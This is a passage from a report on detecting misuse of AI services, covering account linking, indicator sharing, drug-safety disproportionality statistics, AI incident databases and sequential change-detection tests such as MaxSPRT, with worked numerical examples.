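One operation often uses many accounts. A person in rural Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news used 29, and two linked Iranian surveillance units used 16. If someone makes 200 harmful requests from one account, and a detector has an independent 5% chance of flagging each one, the account will almost certainly collect at least two flags. If the same requests are spread evenly over 29 accounts, on average only about one account will collect two or more. The total evidence is the same, but the company can combine it only if it knows that the accounts belong together.

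Some harmful campaigns use thousands of accounts. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign it has measured to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign used more than 3,500 accounts to make nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 860 per account. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. It notes that Google has also published a tracker of distillation threats.

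Linking accounts has its own base-rate problem. Suppose investigators on the hypothetical service have confirmed one account in a campaign of five, and look for others with the same technical trait. If two of the remaining four have it, but so does one unrelated account in 100,000, the search returns two campaign accounts and 600 unrelated ones. A trait shared by one unrelated account in 100 million would return fewer than one unrelated account on average. Anthropic had something like this rarer trait in a case of about 70 fake local news sites, which looked independent but shared a single deployment identifier that tied them to one operator's account.

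A bigger obstacle is that operations use several companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to edit pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the people OpenAI disrupted were increasingly using more than one model. Even a refusal may not end an operation. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

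Companies respond by sharing *indicators*, which are details such as web domains or account names that can identify an operation elsewhere. This sometimes works. In the Kenyan case, OpenAI noticed someone returning to its service after earlier enforcement, and its tip led Anthropic to an account it might otherwise have missed. Companies can publish some indicators and send others privately to the companies that can use them. For example, Anthropic told Apple and Google how the dating apps had got through their app-store reviews.

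Indicators mainly help find more of an operation that someone has already discovered. Sharing them can also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly bans a marketing agency and a second bans it on the first company's tip, a third might take the two bans as independent confirmation, though both rest on the same error. A tip should therefore include the evidence behind it and how certain the sender is, and the recipient should investigate for itself.

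The company can use tips as an outside check on recall by recording, before acting on each one, whether its detectors had already flagged the accounts involved. If the detectors had flagged 5 of 20 operations that others reported in a year, their recall on such operations would be about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%. Recall across all operations could well be lower, since these 20 were visible enough for someone else to catch.

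## Finding unexpected harms with drug-safety statistics

The methods described so far mostly look for harms that somebody has already described. Drug regulators can also find harms that nobody listed in advance. They search reports of suspected side effects for disproportionality, which means that a side effect is reported with one drug more often than reports on other drugs would predict. An AI company could do the same with its flags and its users' complaints.

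### How a side effect comes to light

The World Health Organization set up an international programme for sharing such reports in 1968, after the thalidomide disaster, according to CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025). (CIOMS is an international council of medical-science organisations, and pharmacovigilance means drug-safety monitoring.) For example, Bayer launched the cholesterol-lowering drug cerivastatin in 1997 and withdrew it in August 2001, after reports had linked it to 52 deaths from rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys.

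Trials of a few thousand people had almost no chance of revealing how dangerous the statin cerivastatin was. In 2002, Staffa, Chang and Green of the US Food and Drug Administration counted 3.16 reported deaths from rhabdomyolysis per million cerivastatin prescriptions, or about one in 316,000. The next-highest rate for a statin was 0.19 per million.

The evidence came from *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, pharmacists, patients and manufacturers send in when they suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. Specialists then code each report using MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that one doctor's "muscle breakdown" and another's "rhabdo" get the same term. A specific injury can be missed if the terms are so broad that they group it with common complaints, or so narrow that they split its reports across several codes. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance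 practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends MedDRA's second-finest level, and allows analysts to merge terms for conditions that a doctor couldn't tell apart in a single patient.

At regular intervals, often monthly, software counts how often each drug is reported with each coded event and flags the pairs that appear more often than expected. Reviewers check whether the drug's official description already mentions the problem, then read the original reports to see whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, whether they stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and what else could have caused them. If reviewers still suspect the drug, regulators can add a warning, restrict the drug or take it off the market. Regulators first warned against combining cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug that made the muscle damage more likely.

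Doctors already knew that statins could occasionally cause rhabdomyolysis, but not how much more often it happened with this one. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) quotes a definition of a signal that includes new aspects of a known harm, such as this higher frequency.

AI companies would probably find coding the hardest step to copy. MedDRA's terms describe what happened to the patient, whether or not anyone suspects a drug caused it, so an unexpected injury usually already has a term. An AI company's labels mostly name things it already forbids, and a harm without a label can't be counted. To find new harms, the company would also need plain descriptive labels, such as *user has sent money to someone they have never met* or *model speaks as a real person*. Clustering could suggest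 some of these labels.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose the hypothetical service launches a voice feature. On one day, its example detector produces about 100,000 flags, 400 of them from the voice feature, and a language model assigns each flag one descriptive label. The model gives the label *imitates a relative* to 12 of the 400 voice flags and 300 of the other 99,600 flags.

| | Imitates a relative | Any other label | Total |
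|---|---|---|---|
| Voice feature | $a=12$ | $b=388$ | 400 |
| Rest of the service | $c=300$ | $d=99{,}300$ | 99,600 |
| Total | 312 | 99,688 | 100,000 |

In drug safety, the rows would be one drug and all other drugs, and the columns one side effect and all others. The *proportional reporting ratio*, which Evans, Waller and Davis proposed in 2001, compares the label's share of flags in the two rows:

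$$\text{PRR}=\frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)}=\frac{12/400}{300/99{,}600}\approx 10$$

The *reporting odds ratio* compares odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d}=\frac{12/388}{300/99{,}300}\approx 10.2$$

The two are nearly equal whenever the label is rare in both rows.

The *information component*, which Andrew Bate and colleagues introduced in 1998, compares the observed count with the count that would be expected if the label had nothing to do with the feature. Voice accounts for 0.4% of all flags, so it should get about 0.4% of the 312 flags with this label:

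$$E=\frac{(a+b)(a+c)}{a+b+c+d}=\frac{400\times 312}{100{,}000}\approx 1.25$$

The information component is the base-2 logarithm of the observed count divided by the expected count. A value of 0 means as many as expected, 1 means twice as many, and 2 means four times as many. Here it is $\log_2(12/1.25)$, or about 3.3.

### Small counts and shrinkage

All three measures are unreliable when counts are small. If the voice feature had received only 32 flags, about 0.1 of them would have been expected to carry the label. A single labeled conversation would then have given a raw ratio of 10 again.

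Such coincidences are common because the software tests so many combinations. A service that compares 200 features, languages and customer groups with 100 labels has 20,000 pairs to check. If the expected count is 0.1 for each pair and nothing unusual is happening, about 1,900 pairs would still contain at least one flag, giving a ratio of 10 or more. Only about three pairs would contain three or more flags, which is why regulators usually require at least three reports.

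*Shrinkage* handles the problem more gradually by pulling estimates towards "nothing unusual" when there is little evidence. The version in R Documentation's *Information component*, the manual page of a drug-safety software package, adds half a report to both counts:

$$\text{IC}=\log_2\frac{O+0.5}{E+0.5}$$

where $O$ is the observed count. With 12 observed and 1.25 expected, the information component falls only slightly, from 3.3 to 2.8. With one observed and 0.1 expected, it falls from 3.3 to 1.3. The lower end of its 95% interval is then −2.5, so the evidence is also compatible with the label being less common than expected. With this amount of shrinkage, one or two reports can never bring the lower limit above zero, however few were expected.

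Adding half a report is an arbitrary choice. The statistician William DuMouchel's *empirical Bayes* method, from 1999, lets the whole database determine how much to shrink. It assumes that each pair has a true ratio $\lambda$ of reports to expected reports, and that these ratios follow a mixture of two gamma distributions (flexible curves for positive numbers):

$$\lambda\sim P\,\text{Gamma}(\alpha_1,\beta_1)+(1-P)\,\text{Gamma}(\alpha_2,\beta_2)$$

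Software chooses the five parameters that best fit all the counts in the database. The method then combines this general pattern with the pair's own count to get a distribution of plausible values for $\lambda$. It reports the distribution's geometric mean (the EBGM) and the value that $\lambda$ exceeds with 95% probability (the EB05). If most pairs have ratios near 1, a single surprising report moves the estimate very little.

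The next table applies the thresholds that Cutroneo and colleagues list as the most common. For simplicity, the last row uses the half-report shrinkage instead of a fitted mixture.

| Measure | Usual threshold | 12 seen, 1.25 expected | 1 seen, 0.1 expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-square of at least 4 and 3 reports | 10.0, passes | 10.0, fails |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with 3 reports | 10.2 (lower limit 5.7), passes | 10.3 (lower limit 1.4), fails |
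| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 2.8 (lower limit 1.9), passes | 1.3 (lower limit −2.5), fails |
| EBGM | EB05 of at least 2 | 6.9 (EB05 4.2), passes | 1.7 (EB05 0.3), fails |

Chi-square measures how far the table is from what chance would produce, and it is about 85 for the 12 flags. The single flag would pass on the lower limit of its odds ratio, so only the minimum count excludes it.

Passing the threshold means someone should read the 12 conversations, which would take about an hour. Since only about one in 1,100 of the example detector's flags is true, all 12 could well be innocent. People may be using the voice feature to rehearse a difficult phone call with their mother, or to record a radio play.

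### Tests against known side effects

Researchers usually test these statistics by checking whether they pick out side effects that doctors already accept. Evans, Waller and Davis applied theirs to 15 newly marketed drugs in the British database and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably symptoms of the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. In *Mining for Adverse Drug Events with Formal Concept Analysis* (2008), Estacio-Moreno, Toussaint and Bousquet applied the same thresholds to 3,249 French reports. They checked 95 of the resulting signals and found that 61 (64%) were already known and the other 34 were not in the literature.

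This is far better precision than an AI company gets from single flags, but the comparison makes the statistics look better than they are. Many known side effects were first noticed through reports, and doctors are more likely to report a side effect they have read about. A high share of known effects could therefore partly reflect what doctors had already read about the drug.

A fairer test is whether the statistics would have given earlier warning. The European Medicines Agency applied the proportional reporting ratio retrospectively to reports from September 2003 to March 2007, when regulators added 532 side effects to the official descriptions of 191 products. Alvarez and colleagues reported in 2010 that the statistic would have detected a little over half of the medically important ones before the usual methods did. That is a substantial gain for such a simple calculation, but the statistic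 missed the rest or detected them later than other methods did.

The choice between the four measures seems to matter little. *Mining Patients' Narratives in Social Media for Pharmacovigilance*, which applied all four to patients' online posts, says they performed similarly in earlier tests, though the two without shrinkage produced more signals. The thresholds matter much more. The European Medicines Agency advises limiting false alarms by raising the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a higher ratio can hide side effects that raise risk only moderately. The agency also found that precision falls the longer a drug has been on the market. An AI company might therefore concentrate on new features and models.

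Screening each age group or region separately improved recall and precision in large databases, but may not help in small ones. The agency tells organisations to test the whole system on their own data because performance varies between databases.

A large ratio doesn't mean a large risk. Cutroneo and colleagues report that studies comparing the ratios with risks measured in patients found only weak to moderate correlations. They also criticize the many published analyses that treat a ratio as proof of cause or use it to rank drugs by safety. A company would make the same mistake if it announced, based on the worked example, that its voice feature was "ten times as dangerous".

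### What distorts the reports

Most side effects never reach a regulator. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), the standard review, collected 37 studies from 12 countries that compared official reports with more thorough searches for side effects. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, and the middle half of studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

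Underreporting doesn't affect the ratios if doctors miss the same share of every kind of side effect, because the missing reports cancel out. Uneven reporting can distort them. Suppose a drug causes an injury no more often than other drugs do, but doctors report 15% of the injuries that follow this drug and 6% of everything else. The proportional reporting ratio would be about 2.5, enough to pass the threshold.

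Publicity makes reporting uneven. After Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, reports of rhabdomyolysis rose for other statins too, which Cutroneo and colleagues call a ripple effect. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) measured a similar surge on a French patient forum after the maker of the thyroid drug Levothyrox changed its formula in March 2017. The press began covering patients' complaints in July. The phrase "side effects" appeared 183 times in the forum's posts that year, compared with 8 times in 2016 and 14 in 2019, and the discussion peaked between August and the following January. The new formula may well have made some of those patients ill, but the count can't separate them from people who were only reacting to the news.

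General bad publicity about a drug increases all kinds of reports about it, so it distorts the ratios less than publicity about one side effect does. Analysts can plot a ratio over time to check whether it rose before or after the headlines.

*Masking* works in the opposite direction, when many reports about one product hide a problem with another. Suppose the hypothetical service has a business customer whose app generates 3,000 extra flags a day for imitating relatives. That label now makes up 3,300 of the 102,600 flags outside the voice feature, or 3.2%, so the voice feature's 3% looks normal. Its ratio has dropped from 10 to 0.9 even though the feature hasn't changed. Repeating the calculation without that customer's flags would restore the signal.

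Duplicates can create a false signal. Two doctors and a manufacturer may all report the same patient, and Cutroneo and colleagues warn that the American database contains some extreme cases of duplication. On an AI service, one person may repeat a failed request many times. If 10 of the 12 voice flags came from repeated attempts by one user, counting those 10 as one would leave 3 flags. The information component would fall to about 1.1, with a lower limit well below zero. A company should therefore count accounts, or linked groups of accounts, as well as flags.

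Patients who take a drug also differ from those who don't. Diabetes itself makes inflammation of the pancreas more likely, so diabetes drugs may appear to cause it. Similarly, an AI feature built for emotional support will attract more people in distress, so it will have a high ratio for self-harm even if it helps them. It would be fairer to compare it with other emotional-support products than with a coding assistant.

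Drugs that doctors prescribe together are another common source of false signals. In an earlier analysis of French reports, opium appeared to cause diarrhoea. The opium was in a medicine that also contained colchicine, which causes diarrhoea, and the makers had added the opium to reduce this effect. Estacio-Moreno and colleagues avoided this error by grouping drugs that always occurred together in the reports. An AI company would have the same difficulty if it launched a new model and a new feature on the same day to the same users.

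### AI incident databases

The nearest public equivalent to a drug regulator's database is a collection of news stories. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers help to compile, had 1,200 incidents by October 2025, and the OECD runs a larger automated one, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to use both to find out whether chatbots had become more dangerous to Americans who discuss suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know in how many such conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The answer depended enormously on what they counted:

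| What they counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Cases those entries describe | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | About 10 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
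| The same, as a share of conversations about self-harm | 60% | 33% | About half |

Two entries account for nearly all of the increase in the second row. One covers OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covers an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Most of the 77 entries from the OECD monitor were duplicates or general articles.

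The last two rows come from a separate estimate by Mengesha and colleagues. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all chatbots and multiplied it by the estimated number of American users, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often chatbots responded badly. OpenAI ran those tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so 4 million is probably too high. The trend is more believable because a constant error would largely cancel between the years, but other companies' chatbots may not have improved as OpenAI's did. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell and a 10% chance that both rose. They considered the rest too uncertain to classify.

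Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where news-based incident counts can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, and to report the miles driven each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most 4 incidents a month, while the official records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, and rose to at most 0.20 after allowing for delays in news coverage.

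The researchers also used each series separately to assign every month a phase, such as rapid growth or a stable high level. The two phases matched in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. News reports are useful for learning what kinds of accident happen, but these results suggest they are almost worthless for judging whether accidents are becoming more common.

News coverage can also prompt more coverage of the same harm, which raises article counts. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar statement to a "study".

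Official reporting duties won't fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues list the main ones:

- The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents from providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and from providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk".
- California's SB 53 covers a handful of frontier developers, and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model.
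- New York's RAISE Act will impose similarly narrow duties from 2027.

None of them requires regulators to publish the reports. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a reporting duty specific to AI. The EU also requires some providers to monitor their products after release, but doesn't specify how they should analyse the data. By comparison, the European Medicines Agency and national drug regulators monitor every authorised medicine through one shared database, EudraVigilance.

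### Where AI differs from a drug

Unlike a drug regulator, an AI company knows how often people use its product, so it can check ratios calculated from flags alone, which can be misleading. Suppose the voice feature handled 400,000 of the day's 100 million conversations. Its 12 flags for imitating relatives would then be 30 per million conversations, compared with 3 per million elsewhere, so the tenfold ratio would reflect a real difference in rates. But if the feature handled 4 million conversations, its rate would also be 3 per million, and the ratio of 10 would arise only because the feature receives very few flags of other kinds.

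With usage figures, a company can use these statistics to detect very small problems. Suppose a feature handles a million conversations a day and a certain label normally appears on three flags per million conversations. The company would expect 90 such flags in a month, and 110 would raise the lower limit of the information component above zero. It could therefore notice about 20 extra cases among 30 million conversations, if its detectors flagged and labelled them. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 20 by reading conversations at random, it would have to read about 4.5 million. Checking the figures every day would produce more false alarms, which sequential tests are designed to limit.

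Causes are also easier to investigate with AI than with drugs. Doctors sometimes stop a drug to see whether a symptom disappears, and occasionally give it again to see whether the symptom returns. Repeating an injury on purpose is often unethical, but an AI company can replay a conversation a hundred times with the voice feature switched off. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, recommend such tests, including removing one component at a time to find the one responsible. But a replay can't show how a real user would have responded to a different reply, so it works best for harms that appear in the model's output.

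AI products change much faster than medicines. If the voice feature went through four versions during the day, and each version had 3 flags for imitating relatives when 0.3 were expected, each would only just pass the threshold. Combining the versions gives more evidence but may hide which one introduced the fault.

The analogy is weakest for deliberate misuse, because people who misuse AI change their behaviour when a company acts against them, whereas a side effect such as muscle damage doesn't move to another drug when a regulator notices it. Disproportionality analysis also works only if the harm is concentrated in a category the company counts, such as a feature, country or type of customer. If the harm is spread in proportion to ordinary traffic, every ratio stays at 1 and the method misses it.

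Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem. Their method assumes that harm accumulates as people use a product, but attackers don't announce their attempts and nobody reports the failed ones. They couldn't classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify voice-cloning fraud only by comparing it with a broad population, because they didn't know how many people the fraudsters had targeted.

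Much of the harm also happens away from the AI service. A patient normally knows which tablets they took, but someone who loses their savings to a scammer may never learn that an AI wrote the messages, let alone which company's AI, and probably isn't that company's customer. The company's logs then contain the preparation for the scam but not the victim's loss. Banks, police forces and victims' charities have evidence of such losses, so the company would need reports from them as well as from its users.

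Drug-safety statistics therefore seem best suited to harm that a product causes by accident, and to common careless misuse that a new feature makes easier. They could also help detect organised misuse that relies on one feature or customer, like the business account behind more than 100,000 child-abuse violations. They are poorly suited to finding a lone expert working on a weapon. For the rarest grave harms, drug regulators keep lists of serious events that drugs often cause, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, and examine reports of them even when the statistics show nothing unusual.

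### Adapting the system to AI

Balendran and colleagues propose borrowing five practices from drug safety, mainly for AI in hospitals. Developers would keep evaluating a system after approval, at different sites and on different kinds of patients. Anyone who comes into contact with the system, including patients, could report an "adverse AI-system reaction", giving the software version, the sequence of events and the working conditions. Hospitals would agree on common terms for coding these reports, and investigators would look for the cause. Each system would also come with a leaflet listing its known harms by frequency.

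Drug leaflets describe a side effect as "very rare" if it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000. Harmful conversations on the hypothetical service are a hundred times rarer than that limit, so the scale would need several more categories to be useful. AI companies could adopt the reporting form almost unchanged, and it is probably the more valuable idea. But the five practices don't include statistical screening, and without it a large company would soon have more reports than anyone could read.

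The 2026 framework from Mengesha and colleagues focuses on measuring harm. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, stating who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, and gives no answer if the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100. In a survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, 80% said they would use the method. It is sensible for known harms, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it won't identify new ways in which AI causes harm, which disproportionality analysis could help do.

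Abraham and colleagues propose that expert panels decide which phase a harm has reached, using statistics as one source of evidence. This resembles the clinical review of drug signals, and their self-driving results are a strong argument against leaving the decision to software.

No AI provider is publicly known to use disproportionality statistics to look for misuse, though providers may do more than they publish. The closest published practice is Anthropic's use of Clio to find topics where its classifiers flag too much or too little. This also compares groups of conversations, but it doesn't test whether a harm is unusually common with a particular feature.

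A provider could check with little work whether the statistics are useful by copying the European Medicines Agency's retrospective test. It would take harms that it discovered late, preferably through outside tips, and recalculate the ratios from the flags and complaints it had stored at the time. If a ratio had crossed the threshold weeks before the tip arrived, routine screening would have alerted reviewers weeks earlier. The provider would also have to count the harmless combinations that crossed the threshold in the same period, because reviewers would have spent time on each one.

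## Detecting change over time without constant false alarms

A company that checks its misuse figures every morning will sooner or later see a rise that is nothing but chance. A standard statistical test accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If an analyst runs twenty independent tests and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20}\approx 64\%$$

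### Many looks and many series

Testing the same series repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst adds each day's cases to a running total and tests the total every evening at the 5% level. Twenty independent tests would carry a false-alarm risk of 64%, but here the risk is about 25% because each total includes the previous days' cases. The risk keeps growing for as long as the analyst keeps testing, and a false alarm is eventually certain. A *sequential test* corrects for this by setting a higher threshold from the start to allow for all the later tests.

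An analyst also runs many tests when watching many series at once, as in disproportionality screening. With 1,000 series, a 5% test produces about 50 false alarms per round. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of series, so each is tested at 0.005%. That keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many moderate rises.

Benjamini and Hochberg proposed a gentler rule in 1995, which limits the share of alarms that are false. The analyst computes a p-value for each of the $m$ series (the chance of a rise at least this large if nothing had changed), sorts them from smallest to largest, and finds the largest $k$ for which

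$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k\,q}{m}$$

The top $k$ series then raise alarms, and on average at most a share $q$ of alarms is false. With 1,000 series and $q$ at 10%, the twentieth-smallest p-value must be 0.2% or less for $k$ to be 20. This method suits a screen that only produces leads for reviewers. A company that watches many series for months needs both kinds of remedy, such as a sequential test on each series with a small share of the total false-alarm allowance.

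### The maximized sequential probability ratio test

The best-developed sequential test for rare harm comes from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a network of American health-care organisations that checks new vaccines every week using the records of about nine million people. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, reports that the network first used an older test that compares "no change" with one specific increase chosen in advance. For one new vaccine, the test gave opposite results depending on whether the researchers chose a 20% increase or a doubling.

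It's easy to see how this can happen. If 24 cases occur when 20 were expected, a 20% increase explains the count better than no change does, but no change explains it far better than a doubling does. The statistician Martin Kulldorff solved the problem by letting the data choose the increase. Let $\mu$ be the number of cases expected so far if nothing has changed, and $c$ the number observed. If cases follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) and the true rate is $R$ times the expected one, the log-likelihood ratio is

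$$(1-R)\mu + c\ln R$$

It measures how much better the higher rate explains the count than no change does. It is largest when $R=c/\mu$, and substituting that value gives the *maximized sequential probability ratio test*, or MaxSPRT:

$$\text{LLR}=(\mu-c)+c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}$$

If $c$ is no larger than $\mu$, the ratio is set to zero, because the test is meant to detect only increases. With 20 cases against 10 expected, the ratio is $-10+20\ln 2$, or about 3.9, which means the observed count is about 48 times as probable under a doubled rate as under an unchanged one.

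Whether 3.9 is enough to raise an alarm depends on the total false-alarm risk and the length of surveillance, $T$, measured in expected cases. The analyst fixes both before starting. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give exact critical values for a total risk of 5%. The value is 3.628 for $T = 20$, 3.820 for $T = 50$ and 3.952 for $T = 100$. So 20 cases against 10 expected raise an alarm under the two shorter designs but fall just short under the longest, which has a higher threshold because false alarms have more time to occur. A single test, done when 10 cases were expected, would raise an alarm at 16.

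These designs can raise an alarm on the first case if it comes early enough, which is rarely sensible. Kulldorff and Silva show that requiring at least three cases before an alarm lowers the critical values, to 3.712 for the longest design, so 20 cases against an expected 10 would raise an alarm there too. They suggest a minimum of three to six cases.

Suppose the hypothetical service normally confirms two cases a week of some kind of fraud. This table converts their results, with a minimum of three cases, into weeks:

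| Length of surveillance | True rate | Chance of an alarm | Average wait, if an alarm comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.5 times normal | 49% | 4.3 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 2 times | 94% | 3.3 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 3 times | Nearly 100% | 1.3 weeks |
| 50 weeks | 1.5 times normal | 98% | 14.3 weeks |
| 50 weeks | 2 times | Nearly 100% | 4.4 weeks |
| 50 weeks | 3 times | Nearly 100% | 1.4 weeks |

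The longer design is much better at detecting a modest rise, but it detects a doubling about a week later. A company is unlikely to stop watching for fraud after ten weeks anyway.

### A signal that held up and nine that didn't

In 2005 American regulators licensed a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. According to the CDC, the US public-health agency, trials had shown more fever after the combined vaccine than after separate injections, and fever can cause seizures in small children. The Vaccine Safety Datalink therefore counted seizures and five other outcomes in the 42 days after vaccination.

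The count crossed the threshold in the week of 11 February 2007, according to Pediatric News (2008). After 25,779 doses there had been 59 seizures, compared with 38 expected. The formula gives a log-likelihood ratio of about 5.0 for those numbers, which is above the critical value even for surveillance that continues until 1,000 cases are expected.

Researchers then investigated for about a year before reporting to the committee that advises on American vaccine policy. The committee dropped its preference for the combined injection. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* compared 83,107 children who had the combined vaccine with 376,354 who had separate injections on the same day. Children who had the combined vaccine were 1.98 times as likely to have a seizure 7 to 10 days later, or one extra febrile seizure for every 2,300 doses. Staff read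 451 medical charts and confirmed that 94% of the recorded seizures were real. The researchers found the 7-to-10-day cluster with software that corrects for having searched hundreds of possible time windows.

At the time of the alarm, the estimated excess was one seizure per 1,200 doses, about twice the later estimate. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of seizure, but early alarms tend to exaggerate the size of an effect, because a count is more likely to cross the threshold when chance has raised it.

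*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports that the network raised ten signals in three years of monitoring five vaccines, and that nine were false. Chance should have produced only one or two false signals, since the network tracked five to seven outcomes per vaccine with a 5% risk of a false signal for each outcome. The other causes included poorly estimated background rates, unsuitable comparison groups and changes in how doctors coded diagnoses.

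A later alarm in January 2023, for strokes after a COVID-19 booster, faded over eight weeks and appeared in no other monitoring system, according to *Responses to Common Misconceptions Relating to COVID-19 Variant-Adapted mRNA Vaccines*. *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination*, a follow-up of 4,933 strokes, found no increase within 21 days of vaccination.

MaxSPRT controls only the false-alarm risk from repeated looks at the data. It assumes the expected count is known exactly. If the true expected count in the worked example were 13 rather than 10, the ratio would fall from 3.9 to 1.6. It also assumes that counted cases won't later be overturned. If reviewers overturn 3 of the 20, the ratio falls to 2.0, and the alarm should not have gone off. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that adding missed cases late does not raise the false-alarm risk, but removing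 wrong ones requires an adjustment. An AI company can largely avoid such removals by counting only flags that reviewers have confirmed.

### The smallest change a company could detect

Before building an alarm, the company should work out how large a change its data could reveal. Dobi and colleagues compare the average of one week's daily estimates with the average of another's. For a 5% false-alarm risk and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, their minimum detectable change is

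$$\text{MDC}\approx(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2}{7}}\;\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard error of one day's estimate. For a simple random sample of rare harm, dividing by the prevalence turns this into a relative change that depends only on $W$, the number of harmful conversations the sample normally contains in a week:

$$\frac{\text{MDC}}{\pi}\approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{W}}$$

The table assumes reviewers label 10,000 random conversations a day without error.

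| Prevalence | Harmful conversations found a week | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 700 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7 | 150% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 | 470% |
| 1 in a million | 0.07 | 1,500% |

Each tenfold drop in prevalence makes the smallest detectable change about three times larger. The formula is only rough in the last three rows, where the counts are tiny, but an exact calculation does not make smaller changes detectable. At a prevalence of one in a million, harm would have to become 23 times as common for a week's sample to have an 80% chance of containing even one case.

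Counting confirmed flags works much better. If the example detector catches 90 harmful conversations a day and reviewers confirm them all, $W$ is 630 and the company can detect a rise of about 16%. Counting raw flags works far worse because they include about 700,000 false ones a week. Harm would have to become more than six times as common to stand out from chance variation alone, and a 1% seasonal increase in harmless traffic would add 7,000 flags.

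Real data also vary more than the formula assumes, because whatever affects one day's figure often affects the next day's too. If half of each day's error carried over to the next, the smallest detectable change would be 56% larger. Dobi and colleagues therefore check their thresholds against past fluctuations. They found that in many policy areas, inconsistent labelling and shifts in topic cause more day-to-day movement than sampling does, and extra labels don't help with either.

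### Why flags jump after a model release

Confirmed flags can still mislead, because they reflect the detector as well as the harm. For user groups $g$ with $N_g$ conversations each, the expected number of flags is

$$\sum_g N_g\left[r_g\pi_g+f_g(1-\pi_g)\right]$$

The total can rise because there is more harm ($\pi_g$), because the detector has changed ($r_g$ and $f_g$), or because the mix of users has changed ($N_g$). A new model can cause all three on the same day, because it may answer requests that the old model refused, it needs a newly trained probe, and it attracts different customers.

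Suppose flags on the hypothetical service rise from 100,000 to 130,000 a day after a release. The company can work through the causes one at a time:

| Conversations and detector | Flags a day |
|---|---|
| Old conversations, old detector | 100,000 |
| Old conversations, new detector | 110,000 |
| New mix of users, new detector | 126,500 |
| Actual traffic after the release | 130,000 |

For the second row, the company reruns last week's stored conversations through the new detector. The conversations haven't changed, so the extra 10,000 flags must come from the detector. For the third row, it compares user groups. Security and biology professionals used to have 1.5 million conversations a day, and the old detector flagged 5% of them. They now have 1.8 million, and with the new detector this increase adds about 16,500 flags even if every group behaves as before.

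That leaves 3,500 flags, which could come from more harm or from harmless people trying new things. The company can only find out by reviewing them. If reviewers confirmed 90 cases a day before the release and 94 after it, the 4% rise is well below the 16% rise that the company could detect in a week, so the company has no good evidence that harm increased.

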